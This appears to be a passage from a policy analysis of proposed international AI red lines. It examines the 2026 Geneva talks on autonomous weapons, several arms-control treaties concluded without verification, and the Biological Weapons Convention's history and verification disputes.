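| Friday night | Negotiate a "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, then one without that presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
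| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The choice of words had legal consequences because a CCW protocol binds the states that join it, while an "instrument" can be anything from a treaty to a political declaration. "Negotiate" suggests that governments are bargaining over commitments, and "elaborate" allows them to develop a text without agreeing to be bound by it.

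The United States and Russia both weakened the proposal during the week, according to Løvold. He reports that only Russia objected at the end, refusing to accept "negotiate" or "prohibitions and restrictions". The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. By 2:00 on Saturday, the text no longer required a binding result, but Russia still refused it. The session ended just before 5:00, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays a report by the Guardian.

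Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist, a legal news service. But under the conference's outcome, the expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will decide only afterward whether to make it binding. That decision also requires consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a binding protocol then too.

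The Swiss foreign ministry and the Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. Thöni told AFP that the next stage should work out which weapons international law forbids and which it allows states to regulate (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The new mandate does go further than the previous one, because it covers the instrument itself and not only its elements. But the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots called the outcome "watered-down". The conference also failed to meet the red lines campaign's own minimum, which was for treaty negotiations to start by the end of 2026.

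### The reasons Russia and the United States gave

The two governments based their positions mainly on existing law and on whether the result should be legally binding. The United States preferred voluntary, non-binding norms to immediate treaty prohibitions, according to Jurist. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already covers autonomous weapons. It also cited a 2024 working paper in which it had asked for a balance between humanitarian concerns and states' defence interests.

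Most of the other governments replied that the laws of war had not been written for automated targeting decisions. Existing law already forbids armies from deliberately attacking civilians, whether a soldier or a machine selects the target. But it does not clearly specify how much a commander must know about a machine's targets before launching it. Supporters of a treaty want to settle that question, while Russia's argument implies that no new treaty is needed.

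Under the removal test described earlier, the refusal counts against the claim that a missing definition blocked a treaty. If that had been the main obstacle, agreement on paragraph 25 should have made Russia and the United States more willing to negotiate, or led them to ask for specific improvements to it. The objections reported in November concerned other wording. The United States had also opposed a treaty in 2021, under President Joe Biden, and it still refused after a change of administration and the agreement on a definition.

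Agreeing on a definition may still have slightly reduced opposition to negotiations. Britain, India and Israel were among the reported opponents in 2021, while the accounts of 2026 single out the United States and Russia. Some of the earlier opponents may have become more willing to negotiate once the subject was clearer, or they may have kept quiet because they knew Russia would block the proposal.

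### How far the test can be trusted

Someone who blames undefined terms for the lack of a treaty could object that paragraph 25 defines the weapon but not what a ban would prohibit. To write a prohibition, governments would also have to agree how much human control the law requires. In den Bosch acknowledged that another paragraph of the September draft used terms that some delegations did not think were agreed or had a shared meaning. Türkiye insisted that the references to "control" and "human judgment" set no new standards. A year earlier, in the debate on nuclear command, Russia had complained that "human control" had no shared definition.

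This is a good reason to think that work on the definition was unfinished, but a weaker reason to refuse negotiations, since governments could have used them to finish it. Russia rejected a mandate to negotiate even after the promise of a binding result was dropped from the text, so it could have joined the talks and still refused to sign a treaty whose terms it found too vague.

Under the consensus rule, one refusal was enough to stop the mandate even if every other party was satisfied with the definition, so the outcome also reveals less about other countries' views. However, Article 8 of the convention allows a majority of the parties, at least 65, to call a conference to negotiate a new protocol (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). Seventy parties had already said they were ready to negotiate, although that is not the same as asking for such a conference. Supporters could also negotiate outside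 the CCW, as governments did when they banned landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They probably kept to the consensus process because a treaty without the United States and Russia would not cover many of the most advanced weapons.

Autonomous weapons also have more military value than most of what the campaign wants to ban. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, attributes the decline in support for limits to rivalry between the great powers and their desire for unrestricted access to new weapons. It quotes US defence secretary Pete Hegseth's call for "maximum lethality, not tepid legality". A state with that priority gives up a great deal by accepting limits, however the weapons are defined. States' refusal to negotiate may therefore indicate how they would respond to a treaty on other military uses of AI, but it is a poor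 guide to a ban on undisclosed impersonation, where governments have much less to lose.

Verification hardly came up in public. Neither Løvold nor Jurist reports any objection in November about checking compliance. The closest statement came from Türkiye, which said in September that nothing in the expert group's report should require states to share source code, training data or proprietary technology. That limit would rule out some of the most informative inspections, but Türkiye presented it as protection for research and industry and did not argue that checks were impossible.

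The silence is surprising because compliance would be hard to check. A drone that waits for an operator's approval one day might attack without it the next, after a software change that nobody could see from outside. A government that wanted a technical excuse could have cited this problem, although, as in the General Assembly votes, there were not yet any obligations to verify.

Governments could still have worried about verification in private. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* describes their concern that a less conscientious enemy would exploit limits on their own forces. Better checks would reduce that concern if they meant an enemy that had signed the same treaty, but not if they meant one that had refused, because the treaty would give nobody the right to inspect a country that had not signed.

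## Arms control treaties concluded without verification

Governments banned poison gas in 1925, nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967, environmental warfare in 1977 and blinding lasers in 1995 without giving anyone the right to inspect, and they have mostly kept all four promises. So the simplest form of the verification claim, that no government gives up a weapon unless it can check on its rivals, is wrong. A more careful version could still be right if the reasons governments did without checks in these cases do not apply to AI.

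### Poison gas

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibits the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and of bacteriological weapons. It covers gas however an army releases it, which closed the loophole Germany had used at Ypres. It does not prohibit making or storing the weapons.

The protocol defines none of its terms, and its English and French texts differ. The English phrase "other gases" seems to include tear gas, while the French *similaires* may include only gases that resemble poisons. Britain said in 1930 that the ban covered tear gas, but in 1970 it exempted CS, a newer type. The United States used tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam and argued that the protocol covered neither. In 1969 the General Assembly voted 80 to 3, with 36 abstentions, that it covered both. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 settled the question for tear gas by banning its use as a method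 of warfare while allowing police to use it.

The 1925 Geneva Protocol did not provide for inspectors or a body to hear complaints. Instead, Britain, France, the Soviet Union and many other countries declared that they would stop observing it if an enemy broke it, which in practice made it a ban on using gas first.

This arrangement survived the Second World War. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) report in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a review of attempts to limit weapons since ancient times, that Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas. None of them used gas significantly against the others in battle, although Britain planned to use it if Germany invaded. Scharre and Lamberth think both sides expected retaliation and knew by then that gas would not decide a battle against troops with masks.

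The violations mostly fit this explanation. Japan used gas against China, which had none. Egypt used it in Yemen in the 1960s, and the Syrian government used it in its civil war, both against people who could not retaliate with gas. The vague wording caused decades of argument about tear gas, but hardly anyone doubted that the protocol covered mustard gas.

### Nuclear weapons in orbit

The Outer Space Treaty forbids states from placing in orbit any object carrying nuclear weapons "or any other kinds of weapons of mass destruction". It does not define weapons of mass destruction, but a UN commission had done so in 1948, listing atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons. The main uncertainty was over the meaning of "orbit", which allowed the Soviet Union to develop its fractional orbital missile. Ordinary nuclear missiles also pass through space, but they do not enter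 orbit, so both superpowers could keep them.

A party may visit another's station on the Moon, but it has no right to inspect a satellite. Governments rely instead on their own satellites, sensors and intelligence, known as national technical means. Radar can detect a launch and track whatever reaches orbit, but it cannot show whether a satellite contains a warhead.

The superpowers accepted this weakness because they saw little use for weapons in orbit. A missile on the ground or in a submarine is easier to maintain and control, while a bomb in low orbit passes over a given target only a few times a day. An orbital arsenal large enough to threaten the other side would also have taken many launches, and a single hidden bomb would have broken the treaty without changing the military balance.

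That reasoning is weaker now that armies depend on satellites, because a single undetected nuclear weapon in orbit could disable a large number of them if it exploded. In 2024 American officials accused Russia of developing a satellite that could carry such a weapon for this purpose. Russia denied it, but vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the 1967 treaty's ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit.

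### Environmental warfare

The environmental modification convention, known as ENMOD, bans the hostile use of techniques that manipulate natural processes and have "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects, if they damage another party. The negotiators agreed on interpretations of these three words, as the United Nations records:

- **Widespread** means an area of several hundred square kilometres.
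- **Long-lasting** means a period of months, or about a season.
- **Severe** means that people's lives, natural or economic resources, or other assets suffer serious or significant harm.

An effect has to meet only one of the three tests. If an army made rain for a week and flooded 400 square kilometres, the effect would qualify as widespread even though it was brief. Clearing fog from an airfield for a morning would meet none of the tests.

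The precise thresholds did not settle what counts as a technique. Jarose's *A Sleeping Giant?* traces this dispute to the negotiations, where some delegates had future technology in mind and others also meant to cover old methods such as burning forests. After Iraq set fire to Kuwait's oil wells in 1991, Argentina called this a clear example of what the convention prohibits, although Iraq was not a party to it. One legal scholar replied that Iraq had not deliberately manipulated a natural process. In 1992 the parties agreed that herbicides count if they upset the ecological balance of a region, but they could not agree on whether other simple methods count.

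A party that suspects a violation cannot demand an inspection, but it can ask for consultations, call a committee of experts or complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

Declassified American papers show why the United States accepted a ban on environmental warfare without verification. It had tried to make rain over Southeast Asia between 1966 and 1972 to wash out North Vietnamese supply routes. *Possible International Restraints on Environmental Warfare*, a White House staff paper by Guhin from August 1974, described the results as limited and impossible to quantify. Rainmaking helped only when the right clouds appeared at the right moment. More dramatic weapons, such as artificial earthquakes or steered hurricanes, were mostly theoretical. At a meeting that month, the Defense Department's Robert Ellsworth said the country could not do most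 of what the proposed ban covered, according to the National Security Council's *Minutes of a Senior Review Group Meeting*.

The Defense Department wanted to ban only techniques with long-lasting, widespread or severe effects, which would leave it free to make rain and fog for tactical purposes. The State Department and the arms control agency wanted to ban every hostile use. In *Possible International Restraints on Environmental Warfare*, a memorandum to President Gerald Ford, Kissinger warned that critics would accuse Washington of banning "everything except the things we know how to do and have done".

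Kissinger and Guhin both thought the military case for keeping rainmaking was weak. They still backed the Pentagon's version for the opening talks with Moscow, because other states would probably notice large changes to the environment but might miss tactical rainmaking. Ford agreed. Officials cited verification in private, even though they saw little military value in the weapon, so it was probably a real reason. It led them to narrow the ban, but they still pursued a treaty.

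The US Senate approved the convention by 98 votes to 0, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Scharre and Lamberth count it as a success because armed forces have not adopted environmental modification weapons. But it has hardly tested their restraint, since nobody has learned to cause an earthquake that would be useful in war. Kissinger told the 1974 meeting that both superpowers would have to reassess their positions in a major war. According to the UN disarmament office (UNODA) page *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, the 78 parties have not met to review the convention since 1992, and too few wanted another conference when the Secretary-General asked.

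### Blinding lasers

The 1995 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons prohibits the use of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. It also prohibits states from transferring such weapons to anyone.

The United Nations text (1995) defines permanent blindness as an irreversible, uncorrectable and seriously disabling loss of vision. It sets the threshold for serious disability at a visual acuity below 20/200, measured with both eyes, so a soldier who lost the sight of one eye would not meet the definition. A person with 20/200 vision has to stand 20 feet from a sign to read what someone with normal sight can read from 200 feet.

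This number is the most exact in any of the four treaties, but few disputes are likely to depend on it. They are more likely to be about what a laser was designed to do. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* reports that the Red Cross had wanted the protocol to prohibit blinding as a method of warfare. That rule would have covered a soldier who deliberately aimed a rangefinder at an enemy's eyes. The final wording depends instead on the weapon's design, and it exempts accidental blinding and lasers aimed at optical equipment.

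The protocol on blinding lasers does not provide for inspections. Governments could accept it because they kept rangefinders, targeting lasers and "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily and can stop an attacker almost as well as a blinding laser. Scharre and Lamberth found no sign that any armed force had fielded a blinding laser by 2022, although many could have built one. The protocol is therefore better evidence of restraint than ENMOD, though armies with dazzlers gave up very little.

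Precise wording does not explain which of the four promises held best. The Geneva Protocol has the loosest wording, yet it held between the great powers in the Second World War. The laser protocol sets a numerical threshold for blindness, but no war of that scale has tested it.

### What the comparative reviews found

Scharre and Lamberth divide the causes of successful arms control into desirability and feasibility. A limit is desirable when a weapon's horror outweighs its military value, and they consider military value the most important factor. A limit is feasible when states know exactly what they must avoid, can comply, and can tell whether others comply, and when only a few countries need to take part.

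They conclude that clear lines are essential. Complete bans, such as "no gas", have generally worked better than rules that allow a weapon against some targets and forbid it against others. They also think a ban on a new weapon is more likely to last if it depends on the weapon's purpose, as the laser protocol does, because nobody can predict the technical details. These findings conflict for AI, because a rival cannot easily see what a general-purpose model is for.

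Scharre and Lamberth argue that states need some way of observing each other, though not necessarily a formal inspection system. A gas attack leaves victims and a battleship is hard to hide, but an autonomous missile can look exactly like an ordinary one because the difference is in the software. In a later article, they cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that when one side violated the laws of war, the other almost always responded in kind. Observation therefore matters partly because it allows states to respond this way.

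The ratings of success are judgements and do not show what a treaty caused. If states would never have used a weapon, a ban on it looks successful whatever its terms.

A newer index measures how much checking treaties provide. Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six features, including the number of checking mechanisms, how much access inspectors get and whether inspections happen automatically:

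| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I (American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons) | 58.69 |
| New START (its successor) | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty (medium-range missiles) | 53.74 |
| Open Skies (observation flights) | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty (nuclear weapons on the ocean floor) | 13.82 |

Treaties on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk weapons, with large exceptions. Miars and colleagues think the politics of each negotiation explains these exceptions better than the danger of the weapon does. The highest scores mostly went to treaties between Washington and Moscow, which had similar reasons to demand inspections and similar abilities to carry them out.

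The index was built in a two-day research sprint at Uppsala University in April 2026. Its authors chose the weights, although readers can change them in an online tool. The index doesn't measure politics, so the political explanation for the exceptions is an interpretation. The Antarctic Treaty's low score is odd, because its main parties may inspect any station on the continent at any time. The gap between START I and the Seabed Treaty is probably too large to depend on the weights, but a difference of a few points means little.

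### Conditions for doing without inspections

The four treaties suggest that governments could sign without inspections when the weapon had little military value, the victim of a violation could retaliate in kind, a violation would be visible, or national technical means could reveal enough about compliance. No treaty met all four conditions, and low military value was the most common.

In the rule of thumb for signing, a weapon's low value reduces both the advantage a state gives up (V) and its loss if a rival cheats (L). Suppose V is 0.2, L is 1, the chance of detection is only 0.2, the rival is as likely to cheat as not, and nobody pays for inspections. If the gain from mutual restraint is just 1, the result is 1 − 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.4, so the state signs. But the low value that makes the treaty easy to sign also means that it achieves little. Retaliation, by contrast, makes a rival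 less likely to cheat even when the weapon is valuable.

The next table applies the conditions to the proposed AI red lines. The entries are rough judgements.

| Red line | Do states give up little? | Does retaliation deter cheating? | Is a violation visible? | Can rivals monitor from outside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI control of nuclear launch | Probably | Hardly | Perhaps only after a launch | Hardly |
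| Autonomous weapons | No | Partly | The attack is, but not who chose the target | Partly |
| Mass surveillance | Not if they rely on it | No | Often, to the people watched | Partly |
| Undisclosed impersonation | Mostly | Hardly | Sometimes | Yes, for public services |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Mostly | No | In public models, not secret ones | In public models only |
| Uncontrolled cyber agents | No | Partly | The damage is, but perhaps not its source | Hardly |
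| Self-replication | Mostly | No | If copies spread widely | Hardly |
| Self-improvement and superintelligence | No | Perhaps too late | Perhaps too late | They can see data centres, but not the work inside |

A ban on AI control of nuclear launch is the closest match to the treaty on weapons in orbit. Lamberth and Scharre warn that a rival probably could not observe violations. But a government that handed its launch decisions to a machine would endanger itself as well as its enemies, and a rival would gain little by copying it. France, Britain and the United States have already promised to keep humans in control without asking for inspections. The ban would seem a greater sacrifice to a government that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack and wanted a system that could retaliate without them.

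Autonomous weapons resemble poison gas only in that both sides can have them. The great powers held back from using gas partly because it would have made the war worse without helping them win. But an army that expects autonomous drones to win battles may not mind if its enemy uses them too.

The precedent of treaties without verification applies least well to the red line on self-improvement and superintelligence. A country that secretly got far ahead might gain a decisive advantage before its rivals noticed, and they might then be unable to respond. A government that asks for strong verification of this red line therefore has a much better argument than it would have had in 1977.

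All four treaties also restrict what states use, deploy or transfer, and none prohibits research. During the ENMOD discussions, every American agency opposed limits on research and development, according to Kissinger. Most red lines on AI behaviour would restrict what developers build or release, often before anyone has done harm. The 1972 biological weapons ban is a closer precedent for such red lines because it covers development and possession.

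### The treaties that are missing

A list of concluded treaties makes verification look less important than it was. Suppose governments consider ten unverified bans on nearly useless weapons and conclude eight, then consider ten on decisive weapons and conclude one. A historian who studies only the treaties will see nine unverified bans but not the eleven that failed.

Tefera, Kumar and colleagues (2026), another Uppsala team, examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight. Unverified agreements are therefore common, but this finding does not show how often governments refuse to sign one, because refusals leave no treaty to count. Scharre and Lamberth include some failed attempts, such as a proposed ban on submarines, but could not include every idea that officials dropped before anyone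 drafted a text.

Two treaties on chemical weapons allow a better comparison, because they cover the same type of weapon. Governments banned the use of chemical weapons in 1925 without providing for inspections, but they did not ban possession worldwide until 1993, in a treaty that required inspections and supervised destruction. A state that gives up its own stockpile can no longer threaten to retaliate with chemical weapons, so it has more reason to check that its rivals have given up theirs.

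Anti-satellite weapons show how hard it is to tell why a treaty was never concluded. American and Soviet officials discussed limits on them in 1978 and 1979 but reached no agreement. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that difficulties with verification were among the obstacles to a treaty. The administration was also developing an anti-satellite missile, which it tested against a satellite in 1985. Both countries ended their programmes later in the 1980s without a treaty, as Scharre and Lamberth note, so restraint was possible without agreed checks.

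## The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972

The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention promise not to possess biological weapons, but none has the right to inspect another. Lele (2025), in *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention*, calls the treaty the first multilateral agreement to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction and counts 189 parties. The Soviet Union helped write it and then violated it for about 17 years. The treaty is evidence that states will sign a ban they cannot verify, and that a state can break such a ban on a huge scale.

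### Why Washington accepted a ban it could not check

Governments had usually discussed chemical and biological weapons together. According to UNODA, Britain proposed in 1968 to separate them and deal with biological weapons first. Its draft treaty of July 1969 prohibited making or acquiring biological agents in types and quantities that had no peaceful justification, according to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats. The draft also banned any use of the weapons and allowed a country that believed it was under biological attack to ask the UN Secretary-General to investigate.

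The Soviet Union wanted one treaty for both chemical and biological weapons, and many non-aligned countries agreed. Meanwhile, President Richard Nixon's staff were reviewing the military value of biological weapons. The Office of the Historian's *Analytical Summary Prepared by the National Security Council Staff*, a top secret paper from October 1969, concludes that lethal biological weapons "have no clearly defined military utility". They would add little to an all-out nuclear war, and their effects were hard to predict or confine. Retaliating with them would take too long, because a country would have to notice that it was under attack and then wait for its own germs to infect the enemy. The stocks also decayed, and replacing 16 tons of wheat rust, a crop disease, cost $800,000 a year.

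The same paper describes American intelligence on foreign programmes as "necessarily very limited" and says that almost any industrial nation could produce the agents. Officials therefore knew before the negotiations that they might not detect a violation. Every agency except possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff still opposed keeping a full biological arsenal.

Nixon renounced biological weapons, which the United States considered useless, on 25 November 1969. His directive, the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), limits the American biological programme to defensive research, orders a plan for disposing of the stocks and supports the principles of the British draft. But it keeps chemical weapons to deter others from using them and to retaliate if deterrence fails.

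On 30 March 1971 the Soviet Union changed its position and proposed a separate biological weapons treaty. *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff* described this to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, as a substantial shift towards the American view. Guhin thought Moscow was assuming that the United States would soon ratify the 1925 ban on using gas and germs in war.

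In *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger then explained to Nixon why the United States could do without inspections. On-site verification, he wrote, "could not possibly be effective without also being extraordinarily intrusive" for both the United States and the Soviet Union. Because the weapons were of doubtful use, all the agencies considered a complaints procedure "the only attainable system and hence adequate for these particular weapons". A treaty would also bind other countries to a policy the United States had already adopted on its own.

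The United States had almost nothing left to give up (V in the rule of thumb for signing), and officials expected to lose little if a rival cheated (L). In private, Nixon called the convention a "jackass treaty" and told an aide that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

The Soviet draft left out both the ban on use and the Secretary-General's investigations. Kissinger noted the missing ban on use in his memorandum but wrote that Washington need not insist on it, because a state that possesses no weapons cannot use them. Britain cared more about the omissions. In November 1971 the MP Greville Janner asked whether the government would try to restore the two provisions. The minister, Joseph Godber, answered that the text was "the best available compromise in the circumstances" and that reopening it could endanger the treaty (Hansard, 1971).

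The missing investigation procedure was technically feasible. Doctors can examine victims and collect samples after a suspected attack, and in the 1980s the General Assembly gave the Secretary-General a similar power to investigate outside the convention. Britain gave up the investigations to get an agreement with Moscow, so the treaty's checks were weaker than they could have been with the methods available in 1971.

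The two superpowers submitted identical drafts on 5 August 1971. The General Assembly approved the treaty that December by 110 votes to none, with one abstention, according to Tuzmukhamedov. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975.

### What the treaty provides instead of inspections

The *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling* (1972) relies on three articles:

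- **Article I** forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or keep biological agents and toxins that have no peaceful justification. This is the treaty's general-purpose criterion. The article also covers weapons and equipment designed to deliver the agents.
- **Article V** commits the parties to consult one another and cooperate in solving any problem that arises.
- **Article VI** lets a party complain to the UN Security Council if it finds that another has broken the treaty. The complaint must include all possible evidence, and every party must cooperate with any investigation the Council starts.

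Suppose a government suspects that a rival's vaccine factory is producing anthrax for weapons. It can ask for consultations, where the rival will deny it. It can then complain to the Security Council, but it has no right to enter the factory to collect the evidence it needs. If the rival or one of its allies is a permanent member of the Council, that member can veto the investigation.

No state used Article VI until 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running a biological weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten Security Council members abstained. Western governments regarded the accusation as disinformation, but the treaty contained no neutral procedure for settling the dispute.

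### The secret Soviet programme

After signing the convention, the Soviet Union greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, which appeared to be a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. At its height the whole programme, including military laboratories, employed roughly 60,000 people. They prepared to produce anthrax, plague and smallpox by the ton, and used genetic engineering to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics.

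In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials asked Moscow for an explanation in 1980, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Some Western scientists found that plausible but could not test it until 1992, when a team visited the city and found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on a single day.

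Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes in Leningrad, exposed the programme when he defected to Britain in 1989, 14 years after the treaty took effect. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and ordered an end to it. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's sites, but the arrangement collapsed before outsiders could enter Russia's main military laboratories. NTI writes that the programme "supposedly" closed in 1992. American officials have since said that Russia still has a biological weapons programme, which Russia denies.

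Some former Soviet scientists later said mistrust was one reason for the violation. Intelligence officers had suggested to them that the United States was probably cheating too, since a treaty without verification would otherwise make no sense. This explanation is convenient for people who worked on illegal weapons, and nobody has found a comparable American programme. But the Soviet doubts had a small basis in fact. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that a CIA official had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin in defiance of Nixon's order.

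Eleven grams is trivial beside an industry that planned in tons. But Soviet officials could not know that this was all the United States had, and the United States had no agreed way to prove that it had disarmed. Inspections would have provided one, as well as exposing the Soviet violations.

### The draft protocol and the American refusal

The parties tried to repair the treaty after the Cold War. In 1994 they set up a group to draft proposals that could include "possible verification measures" and become part of a legally binding instrument (Dando and Whitby, 2025). By 2001 its chairman had a text of about 200 pages. Under it, states would declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, and a new international organisation would visit these sites and investigate suspected violations.

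On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the text, even with changes. His reasons were of several kinds:

| American objection | Kind | What might have answered it |
|---|---|---|
| The measures would not catch a determined cheat | Technical | Better or more intrusive inspection |
| Visitors could learn companies' trade secrets | Commercial | Tighter limits on what visitors could see |
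| Declarations and visits could expose research on defences against germ weapons | Security | Tighter limits, or more openness about the research |
| Other states could use the protocol to attack controls on exports | Trade | Different wording |

The technical objection to inspections was sincere. The same fermentation tanks can make vaccines or weapons. American officials had reached the same conclusion about inspections in 1971, when nobody was asking them to accept any. The United States had also accepted intrusive inspections under the chemical weapons treaty, so it did not object to foreign inspectors as such.

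But visits intrusive enough to satisfy the first objection would have strengthened the commercial and security objections. The rule of thumb shows how a state could reject every version. Suppose a state expects to lose 20 from undetected cheating (L) and puts the chance that its rival will cheat at 0.5. Light visits raise the chance of detection by 0.1, a gain of 0.1 × 0.5 × 20 = 1, but expose secrets worth 2. Intrusive visits raise it by 0.4, a gain of 4, but expose secrets worth 5. The state loses 1 either way. A method that detected more without exposing more would change its decision, so in this example the technical problem is a real cause of the refusal.

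If L is only 2, as officials might have judged in 1971, intrusive visits are worth 0.4. A state that expects so little harm will sign a ban without inspections and, for the same reason, will give up little to add them.

American conduct suggests that secrecy mattered a great deal. During the talks, American negotiators had argued for less intrusive visits and narrower declarations of defensive research, which contributed to the weakness they later criticised. The National Security Archive notes that The New York Times revealed secret American projects in early September 2001, a week before the terrorist attacks. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, and the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from ordinary commercial equipment. Officials said the work was defensive and used harmless microbes. Nixon's directive had expressly allowed research into the "offensive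 aspects" of germs when needed for defence, but other governments could reasonably have asked which research still counted as defensive.

The United States also fares badly on the effort test. Instead of offering a better verification system, it proposed national laws against germ weapons and tighter laboratory security, and in December 2001 it tried to end the negotiating group's mandate. The difficulty of inspecting biology was a real reason for the refusal, but Washington probably would have rejected any protocol that opened its defensive research to outsiders.

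### The working group and the AI verification proposal

In 2022 the parties put verification back on the agenda and created a working group on seven topics, including compliance, science and help for poorer countries. The group decides by consensus. Its seventh session closed on 12 December 2025 without a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025).

President Donald Trump had seemed to revive interest in the subject that September, when he told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025) reports in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that Russia called the proposal "brilliant". Some experts increasingly believe true verification of the convention may be impossible, Fluegel adds, and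 none expects AI alone to solve the problem. Fluegel urged governments to treat the speech as a political opening and worry less about its technical content.

The initiative had little technical content. According to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on it, and neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan. The United States submitted no working paper to the December session. On 15 December, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno presented the initiative at a lunchtime event in Geneva. He suggested that AI could help governments fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification in his last paragraph, without connecting it to AI, and called for "new thinking". That day Russia, which had praised the idea in September, blocked the agenda of the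 treaty's annual meeting.

The proposal shows that an administration hostile to global governance can endorse verification by name, but the follow-up shows little effort to achieve it. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that the American delegation questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification at the group's August 2026 session.

By the end of that session, delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5 percent of the draft report, including most of the text on verification. But the draft would only set up another working group to develop verification measures, which might or might not be binding. The agreement on individual paragraphs also lapses if the whole report fails.

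The hardest disputes were about other matters, and CBW Events considers trade restrictions probably the most difficult. Some importing countries want to challenge refusals to sell them biological equipment, while exporters want to keep the right to refuse. Delegates also disagreed about who could pay into a fund and when decisions would need consensus. They quickly resolved an unclear term. Earlier conferences had asked for reports "biannually", which in English can mean twice a year or every two years. Delegates found that the versions in the other five official languages all meant every two years, and corrected the wording.

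The last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement the process "risks imploding".

### What the treaty means for AI red lines

The organisers of the Global Call cite the Biological Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as proof that rivals can cooperate despite deep distrust. When they announced the call online, a reader objected that the convention was a bad example because it had no verification, the United States had already given up its weapons, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme after signing. The organisers replied that they knew this history and that it was why they were asking for verification and enforcement. They suggested an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency and said they would see whether they could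 add a caveat.

The treaty is poor evidence of trust between rivals, as the objection says, since Washington accepted it largely because Soviet cheating seemed unlikely to matter. But the treaty may still have been useful. CBW Events gives it much of the credit for keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread, although the weapons' military drawbacks would also explain some of that restraint.

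Like the other unverified treaties, the convention shows that states can reach an agreement without inspections. But a government could fairly answer that it has learned from what happened next. Under the precedent test, a state that accepted weak checks in 1972 can consistently demand stronger ones now.

The proposed ban on AI control of nuclear launches comes closest to the American position in 1971. Four nuclear powers have already promised to keep humans in control, so a treaty would mainly bind other countries to the same policy. No country would have to destroy an arsenal. The Soviet case still shows that a government may announce one policy and follow another.

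The red line on weapons of mass destruction overlaps with the convention, because Article I already covers a biological weapon designed with AI. A new agreement would mainly add rules for developers whose models could help terrorists or other private groups.

Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, considers calls for such an agreement "disconnected from reality". He wrote after researchers had used AI to design new viruses that attack bacteria. He thinks governments must first share a perception of the danger and a wish to deal with it, and he sees little sign that China or Russia wants serious talks with the United States. He also warns that China might negotiate to slow American progress, just as it once proposed limits on conventional arms that covered American weapons but not its own.

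These are political obstacles, and better inspection would not remove them. But Lewis also argues that germ weapons remain hard to use, even if AI makes them easier to design. That difficulty was one reason the United States could accept a ban in 1971. If he is right, governments would still give up little by agreeing not to use AI to make such weapons, so his case for pessimism depends on their lack of interest in agreements of any kind.

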